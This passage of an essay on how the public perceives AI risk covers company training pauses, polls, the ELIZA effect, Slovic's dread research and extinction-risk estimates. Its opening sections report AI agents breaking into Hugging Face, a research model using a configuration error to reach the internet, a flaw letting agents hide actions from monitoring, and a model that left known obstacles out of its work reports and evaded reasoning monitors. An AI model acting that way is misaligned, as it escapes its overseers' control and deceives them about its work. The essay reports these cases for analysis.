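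### Pauses in training

The companies slowed down for a while. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced models' work in its research clusters, and said the new security requirements had caused costly delays. In August it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold then. OpenAI restarted the largest on 28 August.

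Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble in its records. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic's August update described a narrower pause, lasting several weeks, in the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's August measures didn't prevent another escape. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier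 in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

Companies chose when to begin and end these pauses. The pauses lasted weeks, which is long enough to repair a test environment but probably too short to find out whether a model's aims match what its makers intended. The pauses do show that a company can stop valuable work when it is worried enough, which some people had doubted.

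In late September OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the results of OpenAI's safety tests of the new model. On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September. But it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning, the safeguard that OpenAI says would have caught the Hugging Face attack.

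## How do people come to think the risk is large or small?

Hardly anyone reads the safety test results that come with a new model. Most people judge the danger from their own chats with a model, a film, a news story or what a friend thinks. Any of these can make someone more alarmed or calmer than the evidence justifies.

### Judging from your own chats

Some people judge the risk from their own chats, which are a small and unrepresentative sample. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke and gets a stale pun will find it hard to believe that the same technology could kill anyone, while someone who watches it repair a broken spreadsheet in ten seconds may wonder what it can't do. Most people ask about whatever they need that day, safeguards block many dangerous requests, and few users have left an agent running for hours. They can learn a good deal from their chats about whether a chatbot gives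 bad everyday advice, but almost nothing about whether a model could help a trained biologist or break into a hospital's network.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey of American fears, which found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The correspondent couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who like technology use more of it. How useful people think AI is could also play a part. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), people who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe, for technologies as different as nuclear energy and genetically modified food. But usefulness is a poor guide to the safety of language models, because a model that explains laboratory methods well is more useful to both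 students and attackers.

Wrong answers are an equally poor guide to the size of the risk. In March, 76% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. A fifth of Americans had used AI for medical advice. Mistakes may make a model somewhat less useful to attackers, but they also make it more dangerous to patients who follow its advice.

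Models are also so uneven that anyone can find a failure or a feat to support their view. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. It made them faster and better at tasks that suited it, but on a task designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. The researchers called the limit of its abilities a "jagged" frontier because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

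If a model gets 95% of tasks right, someone who tries 20 tasks has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, and may post it online as proof that the model is useless. A company whose model solves only 2% of 1,000 hard problems has 20 successes to announce. The examples are real in both cases, but they don't show how often the model succeeds. A silly mistake in one kind of task also doesn't rule out a dangerous ability in another.

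### ELIZA and Aunt Edna

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA, which was also the name of the chatbot in the Belgian case. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and reworded the sentence as a reply, so that "I am very unhappy these days" produced "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Weizenbaum was disturbed by how quickly people became attached to it. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

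People tend to see understanding in a program that gives suitable replies. This is called the ELIZA effect, and modern chatbots encourage it far more than older programs did. In a study published in 2024, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Only a third chose the lowest rating, and people who used ChatGPT more tended to rate it higher. If heavy users are also less worried about AI, as the Chapman survey found, then seeing a mind in a chatbot doesn't necessarily frighten people.

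Other people see through the illusion and become too calm. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, the AI researcher Saba tells of an invented aunt who hears a smart speaker answer her daughter and thinks the world is ending. She relaxes when she learns that it only matches sounds to preset actions. Saba offers similar reassurance about language models. He argues that a system setting out to harm us would have to plan, work through the steps and recognise when it had finished each one. He says language models can't do this because they can't tell true from false, and concludes that "entities like LLMs can never be harmful."

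Saba's argument doesn't fit agents well, because each command an agent runs can depend on whether the last one worked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could work this way whether or not they had beliefs. Saba also concedes that people could come to harm by trusting whatever a model tells them, which is close to what several bereaved families allege.

Aunt Edna and Saba both try to judge how dangerous the machine is by whether it has a mind. The ELIZA effect is not evidence of what a model can do, but it can itself be dangerous, because a person who feels understood by a chatbot is more likely to follow its advice.

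### Stories and headlines

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out humanity. He wrote it in 1920, before there were electronic computers, so it isn't evidence about language models. But a century of such stories has made that kind of disaster easier to picture than, say, an allergy missing from a machine-drafted medical note. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a researcher says that vivid thought experiments make a risk easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

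Fiction also makes the risk easy to dismiss. Saba calls talk of an existential threat "bad science fiction". But H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, so a threat's appearance in fiction is no argument against it. It is more useful to ask how real machines differ from fictional ones. Noahpinion pointed out in 2023 that machines in films think all the time and act when they choose, whereas chatbots ran only when somebody typed something. That was a good reason for calm at the time, but always-on agents have since weakened it.

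News stories mostly make people more worried. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that we judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A sixteen-year-old's death, reported with his photograph and extracts from his chats, comes to mind very easily. Such a case shows that a chatbot can give terrible replies, but not how often it does.

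In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can cause great public concern and large economic losses. They argued that technical assessments miss how psychology, society and culture shape people's responses to a hazard. These influences can also lead people to neglect a danger. No one has seen an epidemic that a language model helped to start, so there are no photographs or grieving parents to make that danger memorable.

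### Dread counts for more than deaths

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming and vaccinations. *Rating the Risks* reports that students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power the most dangerous. Experts in risk assessment thought it much safer, but were more worried than the public about X-rays and surgery.

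The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year. The public's ratings followed it only moderately, partly because people also considered how bad a disaster could be. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous.

Participants also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people choose to face them and whether science understands them. Nuclear power was at or near the worst end on every one. Slovic's team could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The nine qualities overlapped so much that two factors could represent them. Slovic's later work calls these factors dread and unfamiliarity.

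The public's judgment was partly reasonable, because it makes sense to care whether a hazard can kill 100,000 people at once and whether the victims agreed to face it. But people can also dread something that hardly ever kills and overlook something that kills every day because it is familiar. Nobody seems to have applied Slovic's full set of ratings to false news, engineered epidemics and suicides linked to chatbots, but his findings suggest how people would respond to each.

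**Suicide after talking to a chatbot** is likely to cause a lot of dread. Some victims are children, the product is in their bedrooms, and a machine that encourages suicide is new and strange. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists danger to children among the things that increase fear. Public concern therefore probably depends more on the details of a few cases than on how chatbots affect the total number of suicides, which nobody knows.

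An engineered epidemic has nearly all the features that made nuclear power frightening. It would be invisible, its victims wouldn't have chosen the risk, and it could kill enormous numbers of people. Fear of it is reasonable even though it hasn't happened, but a frightened person can't feel the difference between a yearly chance of one in 100 and one in 10,000.

**False news** is familiar, and most of us think we can spot it. When it kills, the deaths are scattered and hard to trace. Fine particles in the air are a comparable danger. According to Nieman Reports, people fear them less than scientists think they should because the harm is chronic and awareness is low. But people do seem to fear what AI might do to politics. In the Chapman survey, AI harming the political process was Americans' third-greatest fear, just behind another world war. They may worry that false news threatens elections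 but hardly consider that it could kill a relative.

### One public, four answers

Four polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico. The other two polls are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which covers a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

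| Source | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Blaze | September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

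Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could honestly say they are somewhat concerned and call the risk moderate, but probably wouldn't call extinction likely or the risk high. They would count as worried in only two of these four polls. Events may also have affected the results, since the first poll came before the attack on Hugging Face. But the October poll came after it and still found only 33%, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording.

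Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

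Public concern stayed level over those three years, while models went from making mistakes in school arithmetic to writing proofs that software can check. Concern can't have been following ability very closely. It can't have been following deaths closely either, though the survey question is about daily life in general and the 2026 survey came just before the summer's worst incidents.

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public. When the same organisation surveyed 1,013 AI experts in 2024, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. This may be partly because experts know more about the technology and partly because they chose to spend their careers on it.

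Political loyalty affects the answers too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups have lived through the same advances and accidents, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why only liberals became more worried.

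Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. On this point the public's priorities fit the record quite well, since people have consulted chatbots before killing others, but nobody is known to have died because an agent acted on its own.

### Believing it without feeling it

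In Jain's poll, 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that highly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest some reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see themselves in a story about the whole species. The researchers found that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

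People may also tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" without having thought about it much. Or they may believe it but still care more about the rent when they vote, because they think their vote could affect the rent.

The same gap appears in people who study the subject. For years the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it did not yet feel real to him. In a 2021 report he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would by then have built the kind of advanced agents he was worried about at 65%. These figures implied that if the agents existed, the chance of catastrophe would be only about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). Carlsmith realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he actually faced such machines, and decided that 5% was too low.

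His arithmetic applies to anyone who expects to change their mind. If you put a risk at 1% today, you can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that future evidence will raise your estimate to 10%. If you thought the chance was 20%, your estimate today would have to be at least 2% (0.2 × 0.10). Someone who dismisses the risk now but fully expects the next few models to alarm them should already be more worried. A tenfold rise like Noah Smith's should be rare, unless events were a real surprise or the first number was careless. The rule also applies to people who are 99% sure of disaster, who should think it very unlikely that good news will change their minds.

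Feelings aren't always a good guide to how large a risk is. A nervous passenger becomes more frightened when she boards a plane, even though her boarding doesn't make it more likely to crash.

### What "a 5% chance of extinction" means

The best-known figure for the risk of extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023, 2,778 of them responded, though not everyone saw every question. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

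Other researchers answered a narrower question about the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians can't both be accurate, because one cause of a disaster can't be more likely than the disaster from all causes. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

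The Forecasting Research Institute has collected much lower estimates. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The participants spent months reading one another's arguments, but the gap barely narrowed. A later project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

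Insurers estimate a forty-year-old's chance of dying this year by counting deaths among millions of other forty-year-olds. Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from superhuman AI this way, because there are no past cases to count. A forecaster's record on elections is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that she can tell a 0.4% chance of extinction from a 3% chance, and no one could score the forecast if extinction happened.

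The median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The median is 5%, but the average is about 21%. If the most worried researcher raises their answer to 99%, the median is still 5%.

The format of a survey question can greatly change people's estimates of the risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a percentage, they typically put the risk of extinction at a few per cent. When it gave others examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, the typical answer was one in many millions.

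The median of 5% therefore measures researchers' opinions rather than the danger itself. It is evidence against the claim that no serious researcher believes in the risk. But multiplying it by eight billion to get 400 million expected deaths would make a guess look like a statistic.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks.

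*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity distracts people from its present harms. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about that threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different risks.

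The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They didn't consistently make present harms seem less important. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than extinction, whatever they had read.

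The ABC poll fits this pattern. 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

This result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing one thing more means fearing another less. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer worried about extinction welcomes the result but objects to Hoes calling that fear "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding.

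But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Ministers have limited time for meetings and foundations have limited money, so the risk of extinction could crowd out other subjects in their work even if voters can worry about both. Testing that would mean tracking budgets, laws and newspaper space.

### Who gains from fear, and who gains from calm?

Each side accuses the other of having commercial motives. Critics such as Emily Bender see talk of doom as advertising. Such talk can also help large companies if it frightens governments into passing rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

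A commercial motive is a reason to be careful with a chief executive's warning, but it can't explain all of the concern. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises recent predictions of extinction, but traces the reasoning behind them to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965, before companies had chatbots to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop companies from building the product, so they are unlikely to be warning about it to increase sales.

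Companies are also accused of the opposite, playing the danger down. They have reasons to, since safeguards cost money and admitting a danger could lose them a lawsuit. Governments can have similar motives. Donald Trump, who wants America to win the AI race, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But such motives don't explain all of the scepticism either. Bender doesn't sell language models, and she is among the people most sceptical of warnings about extinction.

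Campaigners and critics need attention and money too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* are both for sale, but that does not make either book wrong.

One company can have both motives. OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" for biological and chemical danger, yet in the Florida shooting case it told the court that ChatGPT had only given facts anyone could find. These positions are consistent because they concern different models and different dangers. Both also suit the company, since a powerful product appeals to investors and a harmless one is easier to defend in court.

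A statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up by making it. OpenAI gave up a planned release when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions, whereas a general warning about the future requires almost no sacrifice. An admission of danger from a prominent critic of doom predictions would likewise deserve more weight than a warning from a safety campaigner.

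In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run these companies. That distrust can make them more or less worried after hearing an executive talk about the danger, depending on whether they think he is hiding it or exaggerating it.
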